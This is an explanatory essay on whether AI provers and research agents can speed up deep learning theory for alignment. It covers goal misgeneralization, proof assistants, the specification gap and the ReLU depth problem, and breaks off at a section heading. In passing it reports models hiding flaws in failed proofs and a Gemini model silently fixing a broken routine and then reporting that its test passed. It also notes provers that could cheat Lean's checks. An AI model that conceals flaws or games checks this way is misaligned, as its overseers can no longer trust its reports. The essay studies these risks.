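# Can AI mathematicians and AI researchers speed up deep learning theory in time to help alignment?

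## Why deep learning theory is slow and how AI is meant to speed it up

Deep learning is the method behind today's chat assistants and image generators. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights (trillions of them in the largest systems), and tune the weights on examples until the function gives the outputs they want. The method works very well, but nobody can predict exactly what a given training run will produce. Deep learning theory uses mathematics and experiments to try to explain and predict what networks learn, how training proceeds and how trained networks behave on new inputs.

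Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, think that nobody can trust a powerful system without a theory of how it will act in new situations. Sceptics answer that such a theory is decades away and that powerful AI will arrive sooner. One reply is that AI could do much of the work by proving theorems, running experiments and analysing how trained networks work, which might cut the time needed from decades to years.

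### How a network comes to have the wrong goal

Gradient descent trains a network through repeated small corrections. Engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The update rule is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The program repeats this, often millions of times.

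Nothing in the training procedure specifies how the network behaves on inputs outside its examples. This behaviour is called generalization, and a good fit to the examples explains surprisingly little of it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, cites a result that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels, even random ones, on n points in d dimensions. A large network therefore has a vast number of weight settings that fit the data but behave differently on other inputs, and training finds one of them.

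The standard example of a network learning the wrong goal is an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right. When the coin was moved, the agent still played skillfully but kept moving right. The designers had rewarded the correct thing, so the fault lay in what the network learned from the reward. Inner alignment is the problem of making the goals a network acquires in training match the goals it was trained for.

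Levine reduces the game to a line with an agent, a coin and two possible moves, and asks whether gradient descent will find the rule "move right" or "go to the coin". Mathematicians can answer this for a linear policy, which adds up weighted inputs and moves right if the sum is positive. The answer depends on how the engineer represents the situation as numbers. In one version, the only input is the coin's position minus the agent's. In training that number is always positive and the correct move is always right, so training pushes its weight up. If the coin is then placed on the left, the number is negative and the agent goes left, to the coin. In another version, each possible position of the agent and each possible position of the coin has its own on/off input, and all weights start at zero. Training raises the weights for the agent's positions and for the one coin position that occurs,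 but never changes the weights for the other coin positions. If the coin is then placed on the left, the sum is still positive and the agent moves right, away from the coin, even though both policies had the same training data and the same perfect score in training.

Little beyond this has been proved. The result extends to certain idealised networks of infinite width, under technical assumptions. Levine lists the question as open for ordinary finite networks, even at a width of two neurons and even in the simplest case, where the coin never moves during training.

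A theory that alignment researchers could use would have to answer the same kind of question about real systems before anyone trains them. Given the architecture, data, loss and update rule, it would have to predict which goal the network will acquire and how much that depends on its random initial weights. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists goals that include forecasting when a model is likely to develop scheming tendencies (roughly, feigning its trainers' aims while pursuing others) and which learning-rate schedules tip it toward harmful behaviour. The institute considers most current explanations of such failures to be stories told after the fact. Testing on data from the same source as the training data cannot fill the gap, because a network that learned "move right" would score the same as one that learned "go to the coin".

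### What theorists can predict now

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues made the optimists' case in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a theory is already emerging and that it will look like a branch of physics, a "learning mechanics" that describes training through averages and bulk quantities, much as physicists describe a gas. They base this on five lines of evidence.

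Some simplified networks can be solved exactly. A network without nonlinear operations, started from suitable weights, learns the components of its task one at a time. In the two-layer case, the learned strength a of a component of size s obeys τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), where τ sets the time scale. The strength follows an S-shaped curve that rises earlier when s is larger. The loss therefore falls in steps, and the equation gives their order and timing.

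Infinite limits also simplify the theory. As a network's layers grow infinitely wide, its training settles into one of two regimes, depending on how much one scales down its output. In the "lazy" regime its internal representations hardly change, and in the "rich" regime they adapt to the data. This analysis contributed to a third line of work, on the settings that engineers otherwise tune by trial and error. That work produced a recipe for tuning a small model and using the same learning rate on a large one.

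The other two lines start from observation. Across many systems the loss on fresh data falls as a power law in computing power, data and network size. Under plain gradient descent the sharpest curvature of the loss surface typically climbs to about 2/η and hovers there. And differently built networks often end up alike: image generators with different architectures, given the same random noise, draw near-identical pictures. (How far the likeness extends to the networks' internals depends heavily on how one measures it.)

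Some of these predictions are numerically precise, but they concern losses, curvatures and learning rates rather than what a model will try to do. Simon and colleagues distinguish a physics, a biology and a psychology of deep learning. They put a model's goals in the psychology and place learning mechanics farthest from it. Between the two they put mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of trained networks into parts a person can understand, which they call largely qualitative so far. Their ten open directions include predicting the exponents in the power laws, explaining why some optimizers beat others and defining what a "feature" inside a network is, but none is about goals. They expect learning mechanics to solve these problems within the next decade.

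Singular learning theory, which goes back to the statistician Sumio Watanabe, comes closer to the coin question but runs into a different obstacle. It measures how much room a solution has around it. The volume of weight settings within ε of a perfect fit shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so a small λ means a roomy solution. Watanabe proved that an ideal Bayesian learner, which averages over all settings according to how well they fit, has an expected error of about λ/n after n examples. Among perfect fits, this learner increasingly favours the roomiest as the data grow. This preference is an exact theorem, but engineers use gradient descent, and no one has proved that it favours the same solutions. Levine also points out that nothing in the theory guarantees that the roomy solution is the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that matches it on the training data.

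### Why progress is slow

Rigorous mathematics is slow because theorists have to find a statement that is both true and worth proving, and then prove it. Meanwhile, engineers change architectures and training recipes faster than theorists can prove things about the old ones. This makes it hard to decide how general a theorem should be, since one tied too closely to this year's practice may have little practical use next year. Informal observations also accumulate much faster than anyone can make them rigorous, so mathematicians tend to formalize what experimenters have already seen. UK AISI wants a systematic catalogue of everyday techniques that still lack an adequate explanation, including batch normalization, a ten-year-old method of rescaling the signals inside a network.

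Neural networks are also hard to describe mathematically. An experimenter can record every weight at every step of training, but Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity, because billions of quantities interact nonlinearly and the data are hard to describe. It is hard, for example, to write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values. Alignment adds a further problem, because "goal" has no agreed mathematical definition. Before anyone can prove that a network will not acquire a bad goal, someone has to define what it means for a large collection of numbers to have one.

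Simon and colleagues also see reasons for hope. Experiments take few resources, the field has drawn in physicists and neuroscientists, and some of the most suggestive regularities appeared only with the large models of the last few years. They add that major sciences have usually needed at least several decades to develop, so nobody should be discouraged yet. They mean this as comfort, but for a reader worried about the next ten years, it is close to the sceptic's point that theory will come too late.

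### Four stages of theory work

Whether AI can help depends on the stage of the work. The four stages are choosing a question, formulating it, proving results or running experiments, and checking both the result and how well it fits real networks.

Research on the coin example has four stages. First, someone decided to ask why an agent learns the wrong goal. Second, someone made the question precise by choosing definitions and assumptions: a line instead of a game, a two-layer network, a particular loss, a small fraction ε of training episodes with the coin at a random spot, and, as the target, the probability that the network follows "move right" when the two rules disagree. The third stage is the proof or a batch of simulated runs. In the fourth, someone checks that the argument is sound and asks whether we can learn anything about a language model from a fact about a two-neuron network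 on a line. These stages can take very different amounts of time. If machines speed up only the third, people working at their old pace on the other three will limit how fast the research goes.

There are early signs of help outside the third stage. Levine reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Fable model wrote about 200 pages of open problems overnight. He had OpenAI's Sol model audit them for openness, precision and relevance to safety, and the problems that passed became the start of a public list. During the audit, Sol also found a gap in a published proof by Andrew Critch about programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. This shows models doing useful work at the first, second and fourth stages, but it is one anecdote, and the flawed proof was in logic, where correctness is unusually clear-cut. It also doesn't show that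 any of the problems are the right ones to work on.

### The sceptic's argument and the reply

The case against betting on theory runs roughly as follows.

1. To help with inner alignment, a theory must predict which goals a network acquires, or at least how it will behave far from its training examples.
2. No present theory does this, and at the pace of past research it will take decades to build one that does.
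3. Transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, in particular by doing most research itself, will probably arrive sooner.
4. A theory that arrives after the systems it was supposed to make safe cannot make them safe.

So work on deep learning theory, however good as science, does little for alignment.

One can dispute the first premise. Simon and colleagues note that partial theories are already useful, for instance in setting learning rates, and they hope that better foundations will strengthen interpretability long before anyone has a theory of a whole language model. This is a fair point about usefulness in general, but it is weaker for inner alignment, where the partial results are most limited.

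The relevant reply disputes the sceptic's second premise. The estimate of "decades" extrapolates from human researchers working at human speed, and three kinds of tool might make it wrong. Automated theorem proving searches for mathematical proofs by machine. AI research agents plan and carry out many steps of a project, including code and experiments. Automated interpretability uses AI systems to find and describe what the parts of a network compute. If these tools let a field do thirty years of work in three, the sceptic's premises no longer support the conclusion. Two written proposals for applying AI mathematicians to alignment theory already rely on roughly this reasoning.

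One objection is that AI's help will come too late. An AI system good enough to choose and formulate deep questions about learning may be nearly the transformative AI of the third premise. If so, theorists will get powerful assistants only shortly before the deadline, and forecasters disagree widely about how much time that would leave. Simon and colleagues address the related worry that AI will understand itself before we do. They think it unlikely that AI working in isolation will suddenly solve the subject, and they expect a transitional period in which human scientists make the breakthroughs with AI's help. They add that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory that people can read. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, rates this the weakest of their replies, largely because the reviewer considers present work less useful than they do. A transitional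 period is plausible, but whether the help comes in time depends on how long the period lasts, which they do not estimate.

The other objection is that someone must verify what the machines produce. An AI system can write arguments faster than people can read them, and some will look right but be wrong. It is also somewhat odd to take a theory of AI safety on trust from the kind of system whose trustworthiness is in question.

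For proofs, mathematicians have a partial answer in the proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks proofs mechanically. The user writes the definitions and the claim in a formal language, which is closer to computer code than to ordinary mathematical prose. The proof is written in the same language and must justify each step by a rule of logic or an earlier result. A small trusted core, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Translating ordinary mathematics into this form is called formalization, and it is laborious, which is one reason people now ask AI to do it. Proof assistants are attractive for AI-made theory because the kernel's check does not depend on where a proof came from, so it rejects an invalid proof even if the prover is careless or dishonest.

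*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), which presents a Lean-proving system, notes that a proof assistant certifies a theorem only relative to its formal statement, its dependencies and the kernel, and that people must judge whether the statement captures what the scientist meant. Much of deep learning theory is also experimental, and no kernel can check an experiment. Lean could one day confirm a theorem about the two-neuron agent on its line, but somebody would still have to train larger networks to find out whether they behave the same way.

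## Two proposals to aim AI mathematicians at alignment theory

In December 2024 an undergraduate posted *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. People there tended to see theory as promising if powerful AI was far off but less relevant if it was close. The student thought this view overlooked how unevenly AI abilities grow. If models learn to prove theorems before they learn to do most other research, theory would speed up before other alignment work.

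### Proofs as a training signal

The student expected AI to get good at proofs early because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training program strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. If the task is an essay, a person must read each attempt, which is slow, and a clever essay can fool the reader. If the task is a proof in Lean, Lean can check thousands of attempts automatically, and the program can reward the ones that pass. The student pointed to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes Lean proofs and had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and to the leap that OpenAI's o3 model had just made on a set of very hard mathematics problems.

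The student forecast from this that Lean provers would be near-superhuman within months, and gave theorists two to three months to prepare. Researchers would then have a brilliant mathematician available at any hour, but AI would still be poor at planning long projects, so the scarce skill would be asking good questions. The student advised theorists to agree on formal definitions of the quantities they care about, without formalizing proofs they already had. Each researcher should also write down 100 to 1,000 questions, to avoid losing a week or two deciding what to ask.

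The student also wanted theorists to accept only machine-checked proofs, because models that could not finish a proof tended to hide or play down the flaw. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a theorist describes the same experience. The models' solutions looked plausible at first, but one step assumed the thing to be proved, and Lean would reject such a step.

The forecast was wrong on timing. Seventeen months later, the second proposal still put a comparable system more than half a year away. One commenter had said when the forecast was made that the period of strong mathematics and weak planning could last several years. The student also expected planning to lag further behind than it did. The founders of Resolution, a research organisation that set out in 2026 to automate alignment theory, date the rapid improvement of coding agents to late 2025, slightly before the progress they report in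 research mathematics.

The student later told a reader who wanted to see the question bank that nobody had built it because "the language to ask the questions doesn't exist yet." After a few weeks of learning Lean, the student had found that its users had not formalized most of the necessary objects, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria (states of a game in which no player gains by changing strategy alone). The student started a project to formalize them, but it soon became too large for one person, and then the winter break ended.

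So the plan got stuck at formulation, before any prover was needed. Some of the missing definitions are much easier to supply than others. Mathematicians agreed decades ago on what a Nash equilibrium is, so someone only has to write the definition in Lean, and AI could take over that kind of work. A network's "goal" is harder to formalize because it has no agreed definition.

People later collected questions. Kumar (2025), in *contributing to an open problems list*, asked colleagues for problems to present at an alignment theory conference, and Levine's 2026 list covers eight research agendas. Models can now also work on questions in ordinary mathematical prose, so people can ask them before the Lean definitions exist, but the machine checking that the student considered essential still requires those definitions.

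### Kumar's window

In May 2026 Yudhister Kumar, who had collected those conference problems, put the case for theory as a list of numbered claims. In substance they run:

1. AI will be close to superhuman at mathematics by the first quarter of 2027.
2. AI is improving at mathematics much faster than at automating AI research.
3. There will therefore probably be a period in which people's ability to verify and understand models grows faster than the models' capabilities.
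4. What people can do with that period depends on their tools for producing specifications, their tools for getting proofs and specifications out of models, and institutions able to turn money into useful results.
5. Almost nobody is building the infrastructure to turn more than $100 million of computing credits into mathematics that matters for safety.
6. If alignment is easy, ordinary empirical methods may be enough. If it is hard, guarantees are worth more, and since AI has made them easier to get, researchers should take advantage.

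On the fifth claim, Kumar remarked that few groups pursue theory-driven alignment, though their number is growing. He rated the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, a much better bet than in 2023. He also knew of nobody building AI tools for conceptual work such as metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress, and he called this a much harder problem.

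By near-superhuman mathematics Kumar meant a "proof oracle", a model that settles almost any well-specified mathematical problem more efficiently than people can, except perhaps a single expert on that problem. He expected an OpenAI model to fill this role. For comparison he cited the forecasting group AI Futures, whose median dates were June 2028 for an automated coder and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. If those dates are right, the window would last between one and two years.

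Kumar got his funding estimate from an AI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which put total investment in four organisations at $105–145 million. One is incubating a group that works on generating specifications, another works on formal verification, and a third works on elicitation. The fourth is ARIA, a British government research funder, whose Safeguarded AI programme accounted for $79 million. Kumar called the total tiny beside the $37–100 billion a year that he expected philanthropists to start giving soon. He thought the real shortage was of institutions and talent.

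Later events partly support Kumar. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving has since committed $160 million to Resolution, more than Kumar's whole estimate. But $52 million of that depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs, and Resolution's founders concede that experienced researchers are in short supply.

The weak point in the list is the step from the first two claims, which are about proving, to the third, which is about understanding models. That step requires someone to turn questions about a model into statements that an oracle can settle. Kumar knew this, so he put specifications first in his fourth claim.

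### Turning "this model is honest" into a theorem

The specification gap is the difference between a precise statement that can be proved and the question people wanted answered. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer while a human checks the question. Honesty is a good test case for how hard it is to check the question.

Let M be a model, x a question and M(x) the model's answer. We can't define honesty as M(x) being true for every x, because an honest person can be mistaken. We also couldn't check this definition directly on the questions that matter most, because nobody has a list of true answers to them.

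A second attempt is to require that M(x) = B(x) for every x, where B(x) is what the model believes about x. This is closer to what people mean, but it requires a definition of belief for a large collection of weights. A careless prover could define B(x) as whatever the model answers. Every model would then count as honest, including one built to lie, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. According to *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post by practitioners of formal methods, people very often misdefine a concept by accident in a way that makes the proof trivial. A more serious definition would compute B from the network's internal signals with a probe, a small classifier trained on questions whose answers people know. The theorem would then be about the probe, and someone would still have to argue, outside the mathematics, that the probe detects belief.

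A guarantee for every x is also too much to hope for. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau describes a proof covering any input as ideal but says it seems hard. A weaker statement is that, for questions drawn from a distribution D, M(x) differs from B(x) with probability at most ε. With ε = 0.001, a model that answers a million questions may lie on a thousand of them, and the statement doesn't identify which ones.

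Even this is out of reach for a particular large network, so theorists prove things about training procedures instead. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge rewards the winner. UK AISI cites a version called prover-estimator debate, for which theorists have proved roughly that if training under the debate rules reaches an equilibrium, then on questions from D the model answers honestly with probability at least 1 − ε. The theorem is conditional because it assumes that training converges, which nobody has proved.

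Even if a proof assistant checked every line of that argument, the model might still lie when it mattered. Gradient descent may never reach the equilibrium, the definition of an honest answer may not match what people meant by the word, and users will ask questions that do not come from D. If no question is more than c times as likely in use as it was in training, the chance of a lie is at most cε. With ε = 0.001 and c = 1,000, that bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. If users ask a question that could never have come up in training, no finite c exists. The coin-collecting agent failed in the same way, on a kind of level it had never seen.

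The gap is much narrower in some kinds of software. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* gives the example of the Rust programming language, whose compiler guarantees that a safe program will not generate memory errors. That specification is short and clear. But even with ordinary code, an AI can substitute something else for what it was asked to check. The formal-methods practitioners gave an early Gemini model a deliberately broken sorting routine and asked it to write a test. Gemini wrote the test, repaired the routine without saying so, and reported that the test passed.

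In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob accepts that singular learning theory, a branch of deep learning theory, is correct mathematics. But he objects that guaranteeing its predictions may, in the worst case, require a number of samples exponential in some power of the number of weights. For realistic models, he calls the argument from correctness "true but boring". He adds that this objection is not strong by itself, because the worst case does not arise in practice in many complex systems. Experiments are needed to determine whether it arises for neural networks.

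### The objections and Kumar's answers

The commenters under Kumar's post mostly criticized the same weakness. One argued that reducing a scientific or philosophical problem to well-defined mathematics is usually very hard, because it is usually most of the work of solving the problem. He saw few precise problems whose solutions would excite physicists or economists, and basically none whose solutions would help much with the arrival of general AI. He conceded that a single pivotal problem would be enough if someone could make it tractable.

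Kumar replied that a cheap oracle helps even when the formal statement captures only part of the problem. Cryptographers rely on unproved assumptions and use proofs, failed attacks and intuition to reach a fallible but useful consensus about them. With an oracle, game theorists could compute equilibria in almost any setting, and analytic philosophers could quickly see what their moral theories imply. He admitted that such evidence is harder to interpret outside mathematics, and that he was assuming the oracle was not scheming.

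This is a retreat to a weaker but more believable claim, that the oracle would speed up the people looking for the right problems instead of solving alignment problems itself. In the honesty example, it could show within minutes that a proposed definition counts a known liar as honest, which would save theorists from building on it, but it would not supply a definition that works. The cryptographic analogy also makes alignment seem better defined than it is, because alignment researchers often cannot say exactly what it would mean to break an assumption, as cryptographers can.

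Levine's list also does not settle the matter, since the objection was that solving such problems would not help much. A commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* judged many of the older alignment problems either ill-defined or intractable, and a working mathematician agreed. Some concern arbitrary programs, which are so varied that even an oracle could prove little about them. Others need philosophical progress before anyone can list the properties a solution should have.

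Another commenter doubted that AI good at proving theorems would also come up with good mathematical ideas, and he thought alignment needed conceptual insight more than additional guarantees. Kumar agreed about what alignment needs, but answered that theory-building would still go faster because researchers could so easily test the consequences of a definition. He also thought AI with only the first skill was less likely than the commenter did, though neither gave evidence for his estimate. Kumar's concession weakens his sixth claim, since easily produced guarantees do little for a hard problem if researchers lack the concept that the guarantee should be about. Resolution's founders, who have reason to be optimistic about machine theorists, also say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that models do not yet have the judgment of the best human researchers.

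A third commenter said the bottleneck comes before formalization, in turning concepts into mathematics, and suggested that people and AI do philosophy together. Kumar welcomed the joint work but disagreed that the bottleneck was entirely there. He agreed that some questions are too far from a usable formal statement, such as whether different starting points would reliably lead to the same moral views. He thought others were closer, such as how to decompose a neural network into circuits, the parts that carry out particular computations.

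Kumar's distinction is useful for deep learning theory. The weights, the loss and the update rule are already mathematical objects, and the claim that one small part of a network reproduces the output of the whole to within some error is a precise statement. An oracle could start on such questions now. The question of which goal a network will acquire does not yet have a precise mathematical form. Kumar wrote that formalizing properties of mind is plausibly central to solving alignment in full generality.

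A commenter pointed Kumar to the post by the formal-methods practitioners. Kumar, who already knew it, replied that once a near-superhuman oracle exists, most bad formal work will come from the specification gap, and more data and scale will fix the other problems. The post lists several of these other problems. A model may slip in an axiom that its user would not accept, and one proof assistant has a "trust me" setting that lets its user prove that 1 + 1 = 3. A commenter on the post noted that Lean could run arbitrary code while compiling a proof, so a sound kernel is not quite enough when the prover might cheat. Lean's developers have since documented a checker meant to withstand deliberate attack, which supports Kumar's view that these are engineering faults.

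As a precaution, the same commenter wrote the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible. That works for one careful person with a few theorems, but a proof oracle would create demand for so many statements that AI would have to write them too.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, explain why that would be risky. They call a task crisp if success can be verified and experts agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria, as with judging what a result implies. On some fuzzy tasks human judgment is systematically wrong, so a model trained on human approval learns to make the mistakes that people miss. If AI produced ten papers with evidence that the next model is not scheming, and all ten relied on the same unexamined assumption, anyone who treated them as independent evidence would be far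 too confident. A thousand Lean theorems that share one definition of honesty would have the same flaw, and their formal correctness would make it easier to overlook.

### Does theory help safety more than capabilities?

Kumar's main claim was that better theory benefits safety more than it benefits capabilities (what AI systems can do). A commenter asked how, and which theoretical framework was more useful for safety.

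Kumar answered that theory has hardly affected the development of deep learning over some twenty years. The one clear exception he named was muP, the recipe for carrying a learning rate over from a small model to a large one. He compared deep learning to the American economy, which grew for 150 years, but not because a committee of growth economists planned it. The commenter replied that many results are not yet useful for capabilities but could become so. A full understanding of singular learning theory might lead to better optimizers, and computational mechanics, another theory of what models represent internally, might produce ways of steering models that serve either alignment or capabilities.

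The commenter has the stronger argument. Theory has usually arrived after engineers had found something that worked, but that was theory done at human speed, and Kumar argues that AI will change that speed. If theory becomes fast and cheap, companies that spend fortunes on training runs will want it as well.

Another argument in the thread is stronger. Developers can improve capabilities without any theory, by trying many things and keeping what works, whereas safety requires something that works every time. An engineer can test fifty optimizers, but nobody can safely release fifty superintelligent systems to see which ones behave. Additional theory is therefore worth more to safety research, which often can't rely on trial and error instead. This holds only for theory that addresses the safety question, so the specification gap limits this argument too.

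The tools for doing theory raise a separate worry. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that the same weaknesses may hold back both safety and ordinary AI research: models reason badly about messy concepts and are unreliable where there is no ground truth. Fixing these weaknesses would speed up both and leave everyone less time. In *Define, measure and improve reasoning qualities*, weyxie makes a similar complaint about efforts to improve models' conceptual reasoning, including those of a team at the AI safety group Redwood Research, and finds no explanation of why this would favour safety.

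These worries apply least to a proof oracle, because mathematics has ground truth and developers are already training models on it. They apply much more to the conceptual tools Kumar wished somebody would build. This is a problem for him if his critics are right that alignment mainly needs better concepts, because the most useful tools for alignment theory would then also be the ones most likely to speed up everything else.

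A model can, however, learn theorem proving safely from the outcomes of its attempts, since a failed proof harms nobody. According to *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for UK AISI's alignment team, alignment may lack tasks that a model can learn from this safely. So mathematics may be one of the few parts of alignment research in which AI improves as quickly as it does outside alignment.

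### What theory groups want AI to do

The most complete plan of this kind comes from Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent. Its founders come from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to alignment, and from UK AISI's alignment team. They hope to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. They want models to do informal mathematics at a high level and run experiments, while experienced researchers decide what is worth pursuing. They compare this to giving a professor with good judgment a larger laboratory.

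Resolution's founders argue that theory helps automation by giving researchers a second way to reject false progress. A result must survive both a theoretical argument and an experiment that tests the theory's prediction. The founders say that a proof is worth a thousand experiments and that even a "pseudo-proof" is worth hundreds. The student of 2024 would have objected to the claim about pseudo-proofs, and the numbers are a slogan, since nobody has measured them. The founders do know the danger. Bowkis and colleagues, who include the founders Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, mention compelling but false proofs among the errors of current models. The founders' remedies include simple steps, such as having a model check its work against one from another family.

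Resolution also expects to begin with something closer to software development, in which people and machines gradually build up one large object. This differs from the recent successes on problems posed by Paul Erdős, where a model can run unattended through a long list of well-defined problems.

The founders want to prove safety guarantees that rest on assumptions about how neural networks are trained, then push real training as close to those assumptions as possible, even if the assumptions never strictly hold. They accept this specification gap and plan to narrow it by experiment. They say they are not confident that automation will work in time. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announced that a group of theorists had joined. These theorists have a different reservation, that research on automation might improve general-purpose capabilities, though their best guess is that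 Resolution will avoid that kind of research.

ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* funds a wider range of projects, including Timaeus's work on singular learning theory, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic alignment agenda and a large benchmark for the formal verification of software. AI has the clearest role in Joar Skalse's project, which investigates whether language models can produce large expert systems based on logic. These systems would consist of explicit rules, which people can inspect more easily than weights.

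UK AISI's Alignment Project funds outside researchers. When it announced its first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications, UK AISI and its partners had £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project's list of learning-theory problems also covers using AI for supervision, through systems that debate, criticise answers or help people judge work they could not judge alone. Theorists need to find out when such schemes can be trusted. One problem is to derive a critical learning rate for debate training that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium in which honesty is the best strategy. A solution would supply the convergence guarantee that the honesty theorem lacks. Because the problem is about gradient descent, an AI mathematician could attempt it without first defining what a goal is.

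## The ReLU depth question: an open problem settled with AI help in 2026

In October 2026 five mathematicians settled how many layers a neural network needs to compute a given function exactly, a question that had been open for about five years. AI models supplied several of the important steps. The question involves no goals or beliefs, so people could state it precisely from the start, and the specification gap in Kumar's plan hardly arises. This makes it a favourable test of whether AI can speed up deep learning theory. The mathematicians also published a fairly detailed account of who did what.

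### What a ReLU network computes

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. A gate in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies ReLU. A hidden layer is a row of gates that all read the outputs of the row before it, and its width is the number of gates. After the last hidden layer, the network outputs a weighted sum of that layer's gates plus a constant. With two hidden layers, the network computes

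W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where x is the list of inputs, each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of constants, and ReLU acts on every number separately.

Such a network always computes a continuous piecewise linear function. With one input, its graph is an unbroken line made of finitely many straight segments. With more inputs, flat boundaries divide the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region the function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. ReLU networks can also compute every such function. In 2018 Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee showed that ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers are enough for any such function of n inputs, where the brackets mean rounding up.

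Theorists have known since around 1990 that a single hidden layer, if it is wide enough, can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes on a bounded region. The depth question is whether there is a function that a deep ReLU network can compute exactly for every input, however large, and a shallower one cannot, whatever its width.

### Why the question comes down to a maximum

In 2005 Wang and Sun proved that every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a sum of finitely many terms, each of which is plus or minus the maximum of n + 1 weighted sums. So if a network can compute the maximum of n + 1 numbers in k hidden layers, then k hidden layers are enough for any such function. The larger network runs one copy of the maximum network for each term, side by side. The weighted sums can be built into the first layer's weights and the signs into the output weights,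 so the depth stays at k. Conversely, max(0, x₁, …, xₙ) is itself a continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs, and it takes as many layers as the maximum of n + 1 numbers. Theorists therefore only had to find out how many layers a maximum takes.

The maximum of two numbers takes one layer, because

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

If b is larger than a, the ReLU term adds b − a, and otherwise it adds nothing. The network also has to carry a through the layer, where every gate applies ReLU, so it uses two more gates and recovers a as ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a).

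The maximum of four numbers takes two layers. The first layer has six gates, three to compute m = max(a, b) and three to compute m′ = max(c, d). The second layer has three gates, which compute m + ReLU(m′ − m). For the inputs 3, 7, 5 and 2, the first layer gives m = 3 + ReLU(4) = 7 and m′ = 5 + ReLU(−3) = 5, and the second gives 7 + ReLU(−2) = 7.

Pairing the winners again gives the maximum of eight numbers in three layers, and repeating this gives the maximum of n numbers in ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. Two rounds of pairing handle at most four numbers, so this method needs three layers for five.

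### The conjecture and its refutation

In a paper first presented in 2021, Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no network can do better than the pairing method. This seemed natural because each gate compares only two quantities, which suggests that a layer can at best halve the number of candidates. But a network can also add and subtract the results of many comparisons, and nobody could rule out that cancellations might save a layer. The only unconditional lower bound came from Mukherjee and Basu, who showed in 2017 that computing the maximum of three numbers takes two layers. Nobody knew of a function that needs three.

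Mathematicians then proved the conjecture, or weaker versions of it, for restricted networks. In 2023 Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved it for networks whose weights are whole numbers. In 2025 Averkov, Hojny and Merkert extended their method to fractional weights, showing that the maximum of n numbers needs at least ⌈log_p n⌉ hidden layers if p is a prime that divides none of the weights' denominators. The denominators of decimal fractions are never divisible by 3, so networks with such weights need at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ hidden layers. Also in 2025, Grillo, Hertrich and Loho showed that the number of layers must grow at least like log log n in networks that bend only where two inputs are equal.

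The full conjecture is false. In May 2025 Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, gave a network with two hidden layers that computes the maximum of five numbers. Their formula is

max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄).

Each of the nine terms is a maximum that two layers can compute. For example,

P₁ = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄)),

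Q = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄),

R₁₃ = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₃, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄).

A reader can check the formula by hand. If x₅ is the largest input, then 2x₅ is at least as large as the sum of any two inputs, so all nine terms equal 2x₅. Five have a plus sign and four a minus sign, which leaves ½ · 2x₅ = x₅. If x₁ is the largest, P₁ equals 2x₁, and the other terms cancel in pairs: P₂ with R₂₃, P₃ with R₁₃, P₄ with R₁₄ and Q with R₂₄. This leaves ½ · 2x₁ = x₁. The same argument works for x₂, x₃ and x₄ because the formula treats them the same way as x₁.

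Saving a layer in a small case can also save layers in larger ones. Applying the five-input network to five groups of five, and then to the largest number from each group, finds the largest of 25 numbers in four layers, where comparing in pairs needs five. Bakaev and colleagues nested their formula more efficiently and found that k + 1 layers can find the largest of 3ᵏ + 2 numbers. They could not determine whether two layers were enough for six.

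### From five inputs to twelve

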